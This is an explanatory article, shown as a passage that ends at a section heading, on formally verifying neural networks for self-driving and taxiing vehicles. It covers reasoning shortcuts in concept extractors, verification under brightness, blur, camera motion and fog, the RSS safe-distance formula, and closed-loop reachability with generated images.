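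For a single driving network, testing it directly on the 3,000 photographs would be simpler than the proof and at least as informative about the car's error rate. The proof becomes useful when there are many networks to approve. An inspection body could test g once, on photographs it keeps secret, and then extend the bound to each later version of the driving software with a new proof instead of a new round of testing. This depends on verifiers being able to handle a g reliable enough to trust. The specification networks in the traffic-sign experiment had 15 hidden neurons each, and a reliable detector of traffic lights would need far more.

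The global property covers all images, including meaningless patterns. The specification network g will sometimes wrongly output "yes" for such patterns, and the property then requires the car to brake for them. A driving network can therefore fail the proof even if it behaves perfectly on real roads.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A specification network doesn't have to be trained from scratch. Some driving systems already contain a network with an output named "red light", which could be reused. But research on reasoning shortcuts shows why that name may be misleading.

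These systems are neuro-symbolic predictors. A network extracts concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian" from the image, and a layer of fixed logical rules then derives the action from them. Developers usually train the whole system on correct actions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept outputs that does as well as possible on the training data without matching the true concepts.

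In one example, a car follows the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops every time it should, so training doesn't correct the error. The error becomes dangerous when the same concepts are reused with a different rule. If the network is put in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians during emergencies because the network reports them as red lights.

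Marconato and colleagues derive a formula for the number of ways a network can read the concepts and still get every action right, under idealised conditions. For the braking rule, an image shows one of four combinations: nothing, a red light, a car, or both. The network has to report "nothing" when there is nothing, since any other report would stop the vehicle. For each of the other three combinations, it can report any of the three that lead to braking. The formula therefore gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

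Extra demands during training reduce the number:

| What training demands | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| Correct actions | 27 |
| Correct actions, and a different report for each combination | 6 |
| Correct actions, both for ordinary cars and for ambulances that may ignore red lights | 4 |
| Correct actions and correct human labels for both concepts | 1 |

The second row is a remedy called reconstruction, in which the system must be able to rebuild the image from its concepts and so cannot merge two different scenes into one report. It still permits a network that swaps red lights and cars. The third row is multi-task learning, which adds an ambulance that stops only for cars. The network then has to tell a lone red light from a car, and can only be wrong about whether a red light is also present when there is a car. Only the last row removes every shortcut, but it requires the labels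 that developers wanted to avoid paying for.

### Evidence from driving images

The driving data for this research come mostly from BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes it as about 22,500 frames, labelled with four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 concepts that could explain them. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained a neuro-symbolic predictor called DeepProbLog on the actions and used the concept labels to test what it had learned. They scored it with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the labels. A perfect system would score 100%, and DeepProbLog scored 72% on actions and 34% on concepts.

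It also assigned high probabilities to concepts it predicted poorly. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 84 percentage points, so a user could not have identified the unreliable concepts by looking for low probabilities.

The low concept score is not all due to shortcuts, since some of the 21 concepts may be rare or hard to see. An experiment on adding two handwritten digits, with only certain pairs included in training, gives a cleaner result. Three kinds of predictor got at least 90% of the sums right while reading only about 43% of the digits correctly. They got almost no sums right on pairs that had not appeared in training.

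If a concept extractor's "red light" output actually responds to pedestrians, a proof that the car brakes whenever this output is high shows that it brakes for pedestrians rather than for red lights. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) list verification in the style of Xie and colleagues among the uses that shortcuts undermine. The problem affects a specification network differently if the network is trained on human labels.

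Nor does it fully apply to the dashcam system, whose detector learned from human labels for "red light" and "car in front". But two related problems remain, which Takemura and Inoue (2026) name in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. A "constraint satisfaction shortcut" satisfies the rules without doing the intended task, as the vehicle that always brakes does. A "cognition shortcut" comes from biased data that teaches a network the wrong meaning for a concept. The dashcam images could produce one because the car is already standing still whenever a red light is in the frame. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognise the view from a waiting car. Testing it on frames in which the car is still rolling towards a red light would show whether it had, and the original videos should contain plenty of them.

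### Remedies and their cost

Concept labels are the most dependable remedy, and much of the research tries to reduce how many are needed. BEARS, the method from the 2024 study, leaves the shortcuts in place but lowers the system's confidence where they occur. It trains several concept extractors, typically five to ten, to predict the right actions while differing from one another on the concepts. The extractors have to agree where the rules allow only one reading, but they differ where pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable, so their average is uncertain there. On BDD-OIA this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 84 to 58 points, and from 75 to 14 for the concepts behind moving forward and stopping. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

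The uncertainty also shows which labels are worth requesting. In a test with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects about which the system was least certain. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests with BEARS, but levelled off at about 75% without it, no better than with objects chosen at random.

For driving, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides an artificial counterpart to BDD-OIA. Its software chooses an action, picks concepts that would lead to it, and renders a matching three-dimensional traffic scene. Researchers therefore know the true concepts for every image without labelling them, and can create combinations that the training images lack, including the ambulance at a red light. A network that does well on rendered scenes may still do worse on photographs.

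Developers can also look for problems before training, since many are visible in the rules. The rule "red light or car in front" treats its two conditions alike, and this kind of symmetry lets a network confuse them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) investigates when a set of rules allows only one interpretation and how much computation it takes to check. The August 2026 version of the 2025 overview still lists finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling as an open problem.

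## Can the check cover glare, blur and other real changes to an image?

A verifier can cover some real changes to an image, including brightening, blur and simulated fog, but not with the kind of box that Manginas and colleagues used, which limits each pixel separately. Researchers instead write the change as a formula with one or two adjustable settings, and the verifier checks every value of those settings. The proofs so far mostly concern object classifiers and steering networks rather than braking, and glare is still left to future work.

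### Why a limit on each pixel is a poor fit

When the sun comes out, the whole image gets brighter at once. If every pixel value can rise by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a box containing the brightened images needs a perturbation radius ε of 0.2, which is 200 times the largest radius in the dashcam test. The brightened images lie on one straight line through that box. Almost all the other images in the box show random noise or patterns that no change of light produces, but the verifier has to rule out errors on those images too.

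In the toy network used earlier, the pixels are x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2, and the braking score is s = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9), which must stay above 0. Adding the same amount b to both pixels leaves their difference at 0.6, so s = 1.2 − ReLU(0.1 + 2b), which is at least 0.7 for any b between −0.2 and 0.2. If each pixel can instead move independently by up to 0.2, s can fall to 0.3, and interval bounds failed to prove braking in that case.

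Camera movement fits a box even less well. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for where each pixel comes from when a camera turns left or right. In an image 320 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a one-degree turn shifts the picture by about 3 pixels in the middle and nearly 6 at the edges. A pixel on the rim of a red lamp can switch from lit to dark. A box that allows this change needs an ε close to 1, so it contains nearly every possible image, including the same junction with a green light.

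### Changes with one setting

Brightness needs a single setting, b. If x′ is the original photograph, the altered image is

x = x′ + b, with b between −β and β,

where b is added to every pixel value. Contrast also needs one setting, c, which stretches or shrinks each value's distance from a fixed average μ:

x = μ + c·(x′ − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

If μ is 0, this becomes x = c·x′, which multiplies every value by the same factor, much as a longer exposure does.

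For a fixed photograph, both formulas are linear in their setting, so they have the same form as an ordinary network layer. For brightness, the layer has one input, b, a weight of 1 for every pixel, and the original pixel values as offsets. Engineers put this layer in front of the network and verify the two together, with one input instead of 230,400. If the property fails, the counterexample is a brightness setting, and a developer can look at the resulting image.

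The extra layer does not help if the verifier uses plain interval bound propagation, which turns the range of b into a separate range for each pixel and so gives the same box as before. To avoid this, the verifier can multiply the new layer into the network's first layer. A weighted sum of pixels can then change by at most β times the absolute value of the sum of the weights, instead of β times the sum of their absolute values. For x1 − x2, the weights are 1 and −1, so at β = 0.2 the maximum change is 0 instead of 0.4. CROWN-type verifiers get this benefit automatically because they keep each value as a formula in the original input. Manginas and colleagues would therefore need to change their method as well as their set X.

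A single setting is also easy to split. A verifier can cut the range of b into 16 short pieces and bound each one tightly, whereas halving every pixel's range in a dashcam image would produce 2^230,400 boxes.

The brightness formula leaves out saturation. A pixel value of 0.8 with b = 0.5 becomes 1.3, but a camera cannot record anything brighter than 1, and in strong glare large parts of an image reach that limit and lose their detail. A verifier can include the limit, since restricting a value v to between 0 and 1 equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). This adds at most two ReLUs per pixel value. The capped formula still doesn't reproduce glare, which affects some parts of the image more than others.

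### The Airbus runway classifier

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied the brightness and contrast formulas to a prototype Airbus network meant to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 32 × 32-pixel greyscale pictures as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The pictures come from a project in which Airbus recorded video on 400 flights.

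The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). The researchers then used Marabou, the exact verifier that was too slow for Manginas and colleagues, to check whether those labels could change. For noise and brightness, the analysis finished in time for 1,097 images.

| Permitted change | Images proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 | 87% |
| Each pixel separately up to ±0.05 | 235 of 1,097 | 21% |
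| Each pixel separately up to ±0.1 | 14 of 1,097 | 1% |
| Brightness up to ±0.5 and each pixel up to ±0.05 | 52 of 1,097 | 5% |
| Contrast up to ±10% | 1,103 of 1,145 | 96% |
| Contrast up to ±50% | 839 of 1,145 | 73% |
| Contrast up to ±90% | 241 of 1,145 | 21% |

Most labels provably stayed the same under an overall brightness change of half the full scale, but not when pixels changed separately by a tenth as much. Loose bounds can't be the only reason, because Marabou found actual counterexamples for 325 images at ±0.05 per pixel.

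Elboher and colleagues call the separate pixel changes "noise" and conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They relate this to noise from camera sensors, but a counterexample is the worst pattern in the box, and random noise would rarely produce one. The result is better evidence of the risk from an attacker who can alter pixels than of the risk from a poor sensor. The brightness test, where the network did well, is closer to conditions at an airport, although it assumes that the light changes evenly across the image.

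The exact search was slow, and the researchers allowed up to 80 hours for one image. For each image, they arranged the combinations of noise and brightness ranges in a grid. A proof for a wide range also covers every narrower range within it, and a counterexample in a narrow range also refutes every wider range that contains it. They could therefore follow the border between proved and refuted cells, which settled 59% of the cells without running the verifier.

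They could not combine contrast with noise in this way because the contrast formula multiplies c by the pixel value, and the product is no longer linear if both can vary. Airbus does not intend to use these networks in its products and is working on more robust ones.

### Blur

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A small table of weights, called a kernel, sets how much each one contributes. For example, if a camera shakes diagonally over three pixels, each of the three gets a weight of 1/3.

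Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let one number z run from 0 (a sharp image) to 1 (full blur). For the diagonal shake, the pixel itself gets a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and each of its two diagonal neighbours a weight of z/3. If the pixel is 0.9 and the neighbours are 0.1 and 0.2, the blurred value is

(1 − 2z/3) × 0.9 + (z/3) × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.9 − 0.5z.

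At full blur this gives 0.4, the average of the three. The same calculation works for every pixel, so the whole blurred image is a fixed image plus z times another fixed image. As before, one linear layer in front of the network can compute this.

An earlier method let each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest in its neighbourhood. That covers every blur of the given size, but it also lets neighbouring pixels vary independently. With the smallest blur kernel, the method verified between 0% and 30% of images on small classifiers. Brückner and Lomuscio also tested image classifiers rather than driving networks. They proved most properties when the kernel was small and the blur mild, and still proved some when the kernel was large and the blur strong.

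The number of proofs depends heavily on which other changes to the image are allowed. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) reports 156 to 185 proofs for motion blur alone, depending on its angle, but only 53 to 126 for a wider set of "dual" changes, which includes errors that motion blur alone doesn't include.

Some cameras blur images in a way that no linear formula describes. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, the sensor's manufacturer supplied an exact blur model that verifiers could not handle. The researchers trained a small network to imitate it and placed this network in front of the detector. Its four settings are the target's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness, and the spread of the blur. They consider the imitation's error negligible next to the sensor's own noise. But the proof covers only the imitated images,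 and the Airbus results show that small pixel errors can matter. A cautious developer would measure the largest error and allow each pixel to vary by that much as well.

### A camera that turns or moves

A turning camera moves the picture across the pixels, so the value of any one pixel follows a curve. In an example from Durand and colleagues, the camera turns by up to 10 degrees in front of a traffic sign, and one pixel goes from black to white to grey. A verifier needs straight lines above and below this curve, and the researchers construct them in four steps:

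1. Divide the range of angles into a few pieces.
2. In each piece, compute the pixel's value at some sample angles and fit a line below them.
3. Use a limit on how fast the value can change to calculate how far the curve could dip below the line between samples.
4. Lower the line by that amount.

Suppose the lower line touches the curve at two samples 0.1 degrees apart, and the gap between line and curve can change by at most 2 per degree. Between the samples, the curve can dip at most 0.1 below the line, because it must start returning by the midpoint to meet the line at the second sample. Lowering the line by 0.1 therefore makes it a sound lower bound. The upper line is raised in the same way.

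The method was up to 89% faster than the previous one and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. It showed that a runway classifier and networks from the yearly verification competition are vulnerable to camera movement. The paper illustrates the method with a stop sign but does not test it on a driving network.

The formula covers flat objects, such as signs and road markings, and any scene if the camera turns without changing position. As a car approaches a junction, however, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones and may hide them. The formula leaves out both effects.

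### Letting a network draw the images

Most differences between two road scenes have no simple formula, so Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a network to produce the images in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their framework, SEVIN, checks whether a neural network controller steers correctly on a track in CARLA, a driving simulator, but does not check braking.

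The image generator is the decoder half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The two are trained to reproduce the original image closely and to give similar images similar codes. The images here are greyscale and 80 × 64 pixels, so each has 5,120 values, while its code has eight.

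The check then runs as follows:

1. Drive in the simulator and record images with their steering values.
2. Train the autoencoder on the images.
3. Group the images by steering action, and find the codes that belong to each group.
4. Draw a convex region around each group's codes, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them, and enlarge it slightly if rarer cases should count too.
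5. Join the decoder to the steering network, and let α,β-CROWN check that every code in the region leads to the right range of steering values.

The joined network is H(z) = F(D(z)), where z is the code, D is the decoder and F is the steering network. One of the five properties requires H(z) ≤ 0, meaning no steering to the right, everywhere in the region for left turns. Another requires H(z) ≥ 0, meaning no steering to the left, everywhere in the region for right turns. The other three each require a steering value in one of these ranges: −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, or 0.1 to 0.4.

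For brightness and blur, the researchers altered the recorded images and trained new autoencoders on both the altered and original images. They tested two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. The table shows how many properties they proved.

| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
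| Brightness 50–150% | – | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | – | 5 of 5 |

(In their discussion, Parameshwaran and Wang also mention failures for NvidiaNet at the mildest blur and for ResNet18 at the strongest, but their detailed results list both cases as proved.) All three NvidiaNet failures concern the range from 0.1 to 0.4. ResNet18 also fails that property at the widest brightness range, along with the simpler requirement not to steer left in the region for right turns.

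Almost every proof took less than a second, and the slowest took 1.8 seconds. The researchers also ran α,β-CROWN directly on the pixels for the two left-and-right properties under brightness changes. It proved those properties too but took between 3.2 and 5.0 seconds, so the gain was in speed. The researchers do not report how much each pixel's value could change in that comparison, and the two checks cover different sets of images.

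### What the SEVIN proof covers

The proof covers images that the decoder can produce. The decoder builds each image from eight numbers, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images with 5,120 values, and a new photograph from the camera will almost never match one of them exactly. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers nearly the same way on a photograph and on its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure this difference only on images they have already recorded.

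Their main theorem states that the lowest steering value over the decoder's images equals the lowest value of the joined network over the region of codes. This is true by definition, because both describe the same images. They then extend the result to the original camera images, which doesn't follow.

A red light would be an especially hard case for this method. In an 80 × 64 image, the lamp might fill four of the 5,120 pixels. The decoder learns by reducing its average error over all the pixels, and leaving out the lamp barely raises that average. A proof about the decoder's images might then not cover scenes with a red light.

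A separate problem is that the formal definition builds the region for each action from images for which the steering network already outputs that action. If the network wrongly steers left in some right-hand bends, images of those bends become part of the region for left turns, and the proof can still succeed. Elsewhere in their paper, Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as the actions that the simulator's autopilot took. Those labels would make the proof a real test of the steering network, because they don't depend on the network's own output.

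Under the formal definition, only the images between the recorded ones remain in question. The researchers offer a lemma that every code in a region decodes to an image with the correct action, but a convex region doesn't guarantee this. If two left bends have the codes 1 and 3 and a right bend has the code 2, the region from 1 to 3 includes the right bend. If the lemma did hold for the network's own steering, verification would be unnecessary.

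One way to connect such a proof to real photographs would be to check F(D(z) + e) for every code z in the region and every e that changes no pixel by more than ε. During driving, a monitor would compare each photograph with its reconstruction. If no pixel differed by more than ε and the code lay in the region, the proof would cover that photograph. But allowing these pixel changes would bring back the box around each pixel, which would make it hard to prove anything unless ε is very small.

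### Steering through fog, night and shadow

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use a simpler way to get realistic images. They place the simulated camera at one point on the road and render the view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. The images they verify are blends of the two:

x(s) = clear + s × (condition − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

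At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it shows the full condition. The image again changes linearly with this one setting, although the change can be complicated. At night, for instance, the headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker, which no single brightness setting could reproduce. The low sun puts the whole road in shadow.

The researchers first tried a standard physical formula for fog. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but they dropped it because the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also rejected a dataset that pairs real photographs taken in good and bad weather, because the photographs in each pair came from separate drives and differed in viewpoint. Rain was unsuitable because the simulator draws it partly at random.

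The researchers trained two small networks for each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, one network learned from clear weather only and the other from all the conditions. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They control only the steering, using one camera, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 miles per hour.

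To decide how much steering error is acceptable, Ghalan and colleagues start from the lane. It is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ (in radians), the car's sideways drift after T seconds is about

v² × T² × Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed (8.94 metres per second) and L is the distance between the axles (3.005 metres). They set T to 1.85 seconds, a value they fitted to the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway. A drift of 0.668 metres then corresponds to an error of 0.84 degrees.

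At regular points along the road (133 on the arterial), a CROWN verifier bounds how far the condition can move the steering from its clear-weather value. It splits the range of s into 16 pieces at each point. The researchers average these deviations over the whole road, allowing s to differ from point to point, and the network passes if the average cannot exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction. Each case takes a few minutes to check on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the same case in the simulator.

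They also drove each network around the road three times in each condition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
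| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, proved |

The check and the drives agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no network that passed the check left its lane. The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence for the check because the researchers fitted T there, though they report that the verdicts hold for a fairly wide range of values. On the arterial, where they kept T unchanged, four of six cases agree. One of those four was very close, as the car used the whole 0.668 metres under the low sun.

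For fog and night on the arterial, the researchers found actual combinations of strengths that push the average error about 20% over the limit, so loose bounds don't explain the two disagreements. In these combinations, the fog or darkness varies from point to point in whichever way does the most harm. The simulator applies one strength to the whole road, and no single strength pushed the error over the limit.

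### Failures between clear and foggy

Verifying all the blends between clear and foggy is worthwhile only if the worst case can occur at an intermediate blend. This happened on the arterial with the network trained in clear weather. Its average error was 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 0.37 times the limit under full low sun, so a check of the full conditions alone would have passed both. But the error reached 1.01 times the limit in the fog blend at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit in the low-sun blend at s = 0.60.

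The car left its lane in both conditions, each at full strength, where the average error was within the limit. This is evidence against using the limit to predict what the car will do. Ghalan and colleagues say the intermediate strengths explain the departures, but they have not yet driven the car at those strengths, so nobody knows whether it would fail there too.

Averaging probably accounts for part of the mismatch. The verifier proves a bound on the average steering error, which doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. If the steering is off by 7 degrees at 10 of the 133 points and correct everywhere else, the average error is about 0.53 degrees and the network passes. But by the researchers' formula, an error of 7 degrees takes the car out of its lane in about two-thirds of a second. They chose the average because a limit on the worst single image rejected networks that drove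 well. A limit on the average over any few seconds of road might be a better compromise.

The blends may also differ from real fog of medium strength. Real fog hides distant objects first, whereas a blend fades the whole difference between the two images evenly. The failed attempt with the fog formula showed that images can look right and still affect the steering differently, and the blends could have the same problem. The researchers plan to study glare, rain, snow and dust in future work.

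### A red light in fog

The same method could apply to braking. A simulator could render a junction with a red light in clear weather and in fog, and a verifier could check the braking rule for every blend of the two images. Both networks would receive the same image, so one setting s would control the input to both.

The result would depend on which rule the verifier checks. Suppose there is no car in front and, as the fog thickens, the detector's probability for the red light falls evenly from 0.95 to 0.10 while the action selector's probability of accelerating rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The satisfaction probability, 1 − accelerate × red, starts at about 0.95, never falls below 0.75 and ends at 0.91. The braking rule holds at every strength of fog, even though the vehicle goes from stopping at the light to driving through it. The check would catch the problem only if the fog made the action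 selector choose to accelerate while the detector still detected the red light.

Using a human label instead of the detector removes this weakness. The property then requires the probability of braking to stay above 0.5 for every s, because the light is red however thick the fog is. But in the densest fog the image may contain no trace of the light, so no network can be expected to react to it. Someone would have to choose the largest s for which the property applies, perhaps the point where people can no longer see the light in the blends. In thicker fog, a careful driver would already have slowed down, but the two-network system has no output for speed.

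## How can keeping a safe distance be proved over time?

The braking rule treats a stopped car 5 metres ahead the same as one 50 metres ahead, and it does not account for the vehicle's speed or what happens after the current image. To prove that a vehicle keeps a safe distance, researchers need a rule about gaps and speeds, and an argument that if the distance is safe at one moment, it will also be safe at the next.

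### How much distance is enough?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a formula for the shortest safe gap between two cars in the same lane. They wrote it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The formula covers a bad case. The lead car suddenly brakes hard, and the driver or computer behind takes a moment to respond, during which the rear car may even be speeding up. The rear car then brakes until it stops. The shortest safe gap is

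d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the response time of the rear car
- a, the most the rear car will accelerate during the response time
- b_min, the least the rear car will brake after that
- b_max, the most the front car will brake

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

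Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres while responding, by which time it may be doing 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.125 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. So

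d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres,

or about 40.4. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Front car brakes by at most 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| Front car is standing still | 65.4 m |

The last row also applies to a red light, since a stop line does not move. At this speed and with these brakes, a car that has not begun to respond 65.4 metres before the line may not be able to stop in time.

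The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the front car may brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. In the worst case, once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

### From one moment to the whole trip

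The requirement can now be written in the temporal logic mentioned earlier, with its operator for "always":

always (gap ≥ d_min).

The gap and d_min both change as the cars move, since d_min depends on their current speeds. The rear car cannot always keep the gap at or above d_min, because the front car can break that requirement on its own. In the example, if the gap is exactly 40.375 metres when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it is 39.1 metres half a second later. By then the front car has slowed to 16 m/s and the rear car may be doing 21 m/s, which makes d_min 55.25 metres. The gap is now much shorter than d_min, although the rear car has done nothing wrong and can still stop in time.

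RSS therefore calls a gap below d_min "dangerous" and specifies how the rear car must respond. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is dangerous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds like this never hits the car in front. Suppose the gap is safe now. It must become dangerous before a collision can happen, and at the moment it does, it is still just long enough for the prescribed response, because d_min is defined that way. So the cars can't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument then applies again from that point, so the proof holds for a trip of any length.

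The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. If a developer sets b_max very high to be safe, the formula treats every moving car as if it were stationary, and the researchers say that normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set these values. They don't claim that the car will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it.

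*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving machines, to check this kind of argument. It formalises RSS and proves that cars which follow the model in the direction of travel do not collide.

### A camera that is off by e metres

RSS takes the gap and the speeds as given. A vehicle with only a camera has to estimate them from images. Suppose its estimate of the gap is never off by more than e metres in either direction. The true gap is then at least the estimate minus e, so the vehicle should start its response when

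estimated gap − e < d_min.

With e = 3 metres, the vehicle in the example brakes once the estimate drops below 43.4 metres. The true gap at that point is between 40.4 and 46.4 metres, so the vehicle is safe but may brake up to 6 metres earlier than it needs to.

The speed of the car in front is harder to estimate. A vehicle can calculate it by comparing two estimates of the gap, but if these are half a second apart and each may be off by 3 metres, the calculated speed may be off by 12 m/s. To be safe, the vehicle would have to assume that a car travelling at 20 m/s is travelling at only 8 m/s, which raises d_min from 40.4 to 61.4 metres. Averaging over more frames helps if the errors are random, but not if the network consistently misjudges the distance to one kind of car. If the network misses the car altogether, no useful error bound e covers the mistake.

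One way to obtain e is to use the pixel boxes from earlier sections. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) start from a limit on how far an image may deviate from the correct one. They bound the network's output over all such images and use the result as the limit on the estimation error. The set of possible vehicle states then grows at every time step by the effect of that error. But their method assumes that the network is exactly right on unaltered images, and they remark that bounding its ordinary mistakes is generally very challenging. They also tested the two halves of the method separately, using a small network that tells odd handwritten digits from even ones for the half with images.

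### Following the loop step by step

RSS gives a rule that a controller should obey. When a neural network controls the vehicle, somebody still has to show that it behaves safely, and closed-loop reachability is the most direct way to try. In place of one trip, the calculation follows a whole set of trips at once:

1. Start with a set of states, such as all combinations of gap and speed within certain ranges.
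2. Find every image the camera could produce in any of those states.
3. Find every action the network could choose for any of those images.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every state that could follow.
5. Check that none of them is a collision, and repeat from the new set.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 to 10.5 m/s towards a stopped car 30 to 31 metres ahead, and its network sets the braking ten times a second. Suppose also that for every possible image, the network brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the gap is between 30 − 1.05 = 28.95 and 31 − 1 = 30 metres, and the speed is between 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 and 10.5 − 0.4 = 10.1 m/s. These ranges are the starting point for the next step.

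The ranges have widened, partly for the same reason that interval bounds become too wide inside a network. The new set includes a gap of 30 metres at a speed of 10.1 m/s. This combination is impossible, because only a car that started at 31 metres and 10 m/s can reach that gap, and it has slowed to 9.6 m/s or less. After a few hundred steps, such combinations can make a safe vehicle appear to crash.

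The proof normally covers only the steps the computer has worked through. If every state reachable in the next step is already in the set, the set is called invariant, and the proof also holds for all later times.

The camera makes step 2 difficult. Steps 3 and 4 use a known network and known physics, but no equation turns "a stopped car 30 metres ahead" into a set of images, because the image also depends on the car's colour, the weather, the road and everything else in view. Researchers have tried replacing the camera with an image generator, calculating the images from a three-dimensional model, and bypassing the images by measuring the error in the network's estimates.

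### An image generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s, steered by a neural network using images from a camera on the wing. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. They took 10,000 images at random states from a flight simulator and shrank each to 8 × 16 grey pixels.

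They then trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes the two state numbers and two latent variables, which account for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to the steering network creates a single network that computes a steering angle from only these four inputs. SEVIN joins its decoder to a steering network in much the same way, but checks only single images.

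To follow the loop, the researchers divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the lowest and highest steering angles over all values of the latent variables, and the researchers then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial angle is reasonably small. When it started within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right direction, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre line after 16 seconds. This region is invariant, meaning that the aircraft never leaves it, so the proof has no time limit.

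The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is a sensible check, but similar images can still affect the steering differently, as the rejected fog formula showed. The training images also come from 200 metres of one simulated runway, and the researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

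### Emergency braking with generated images

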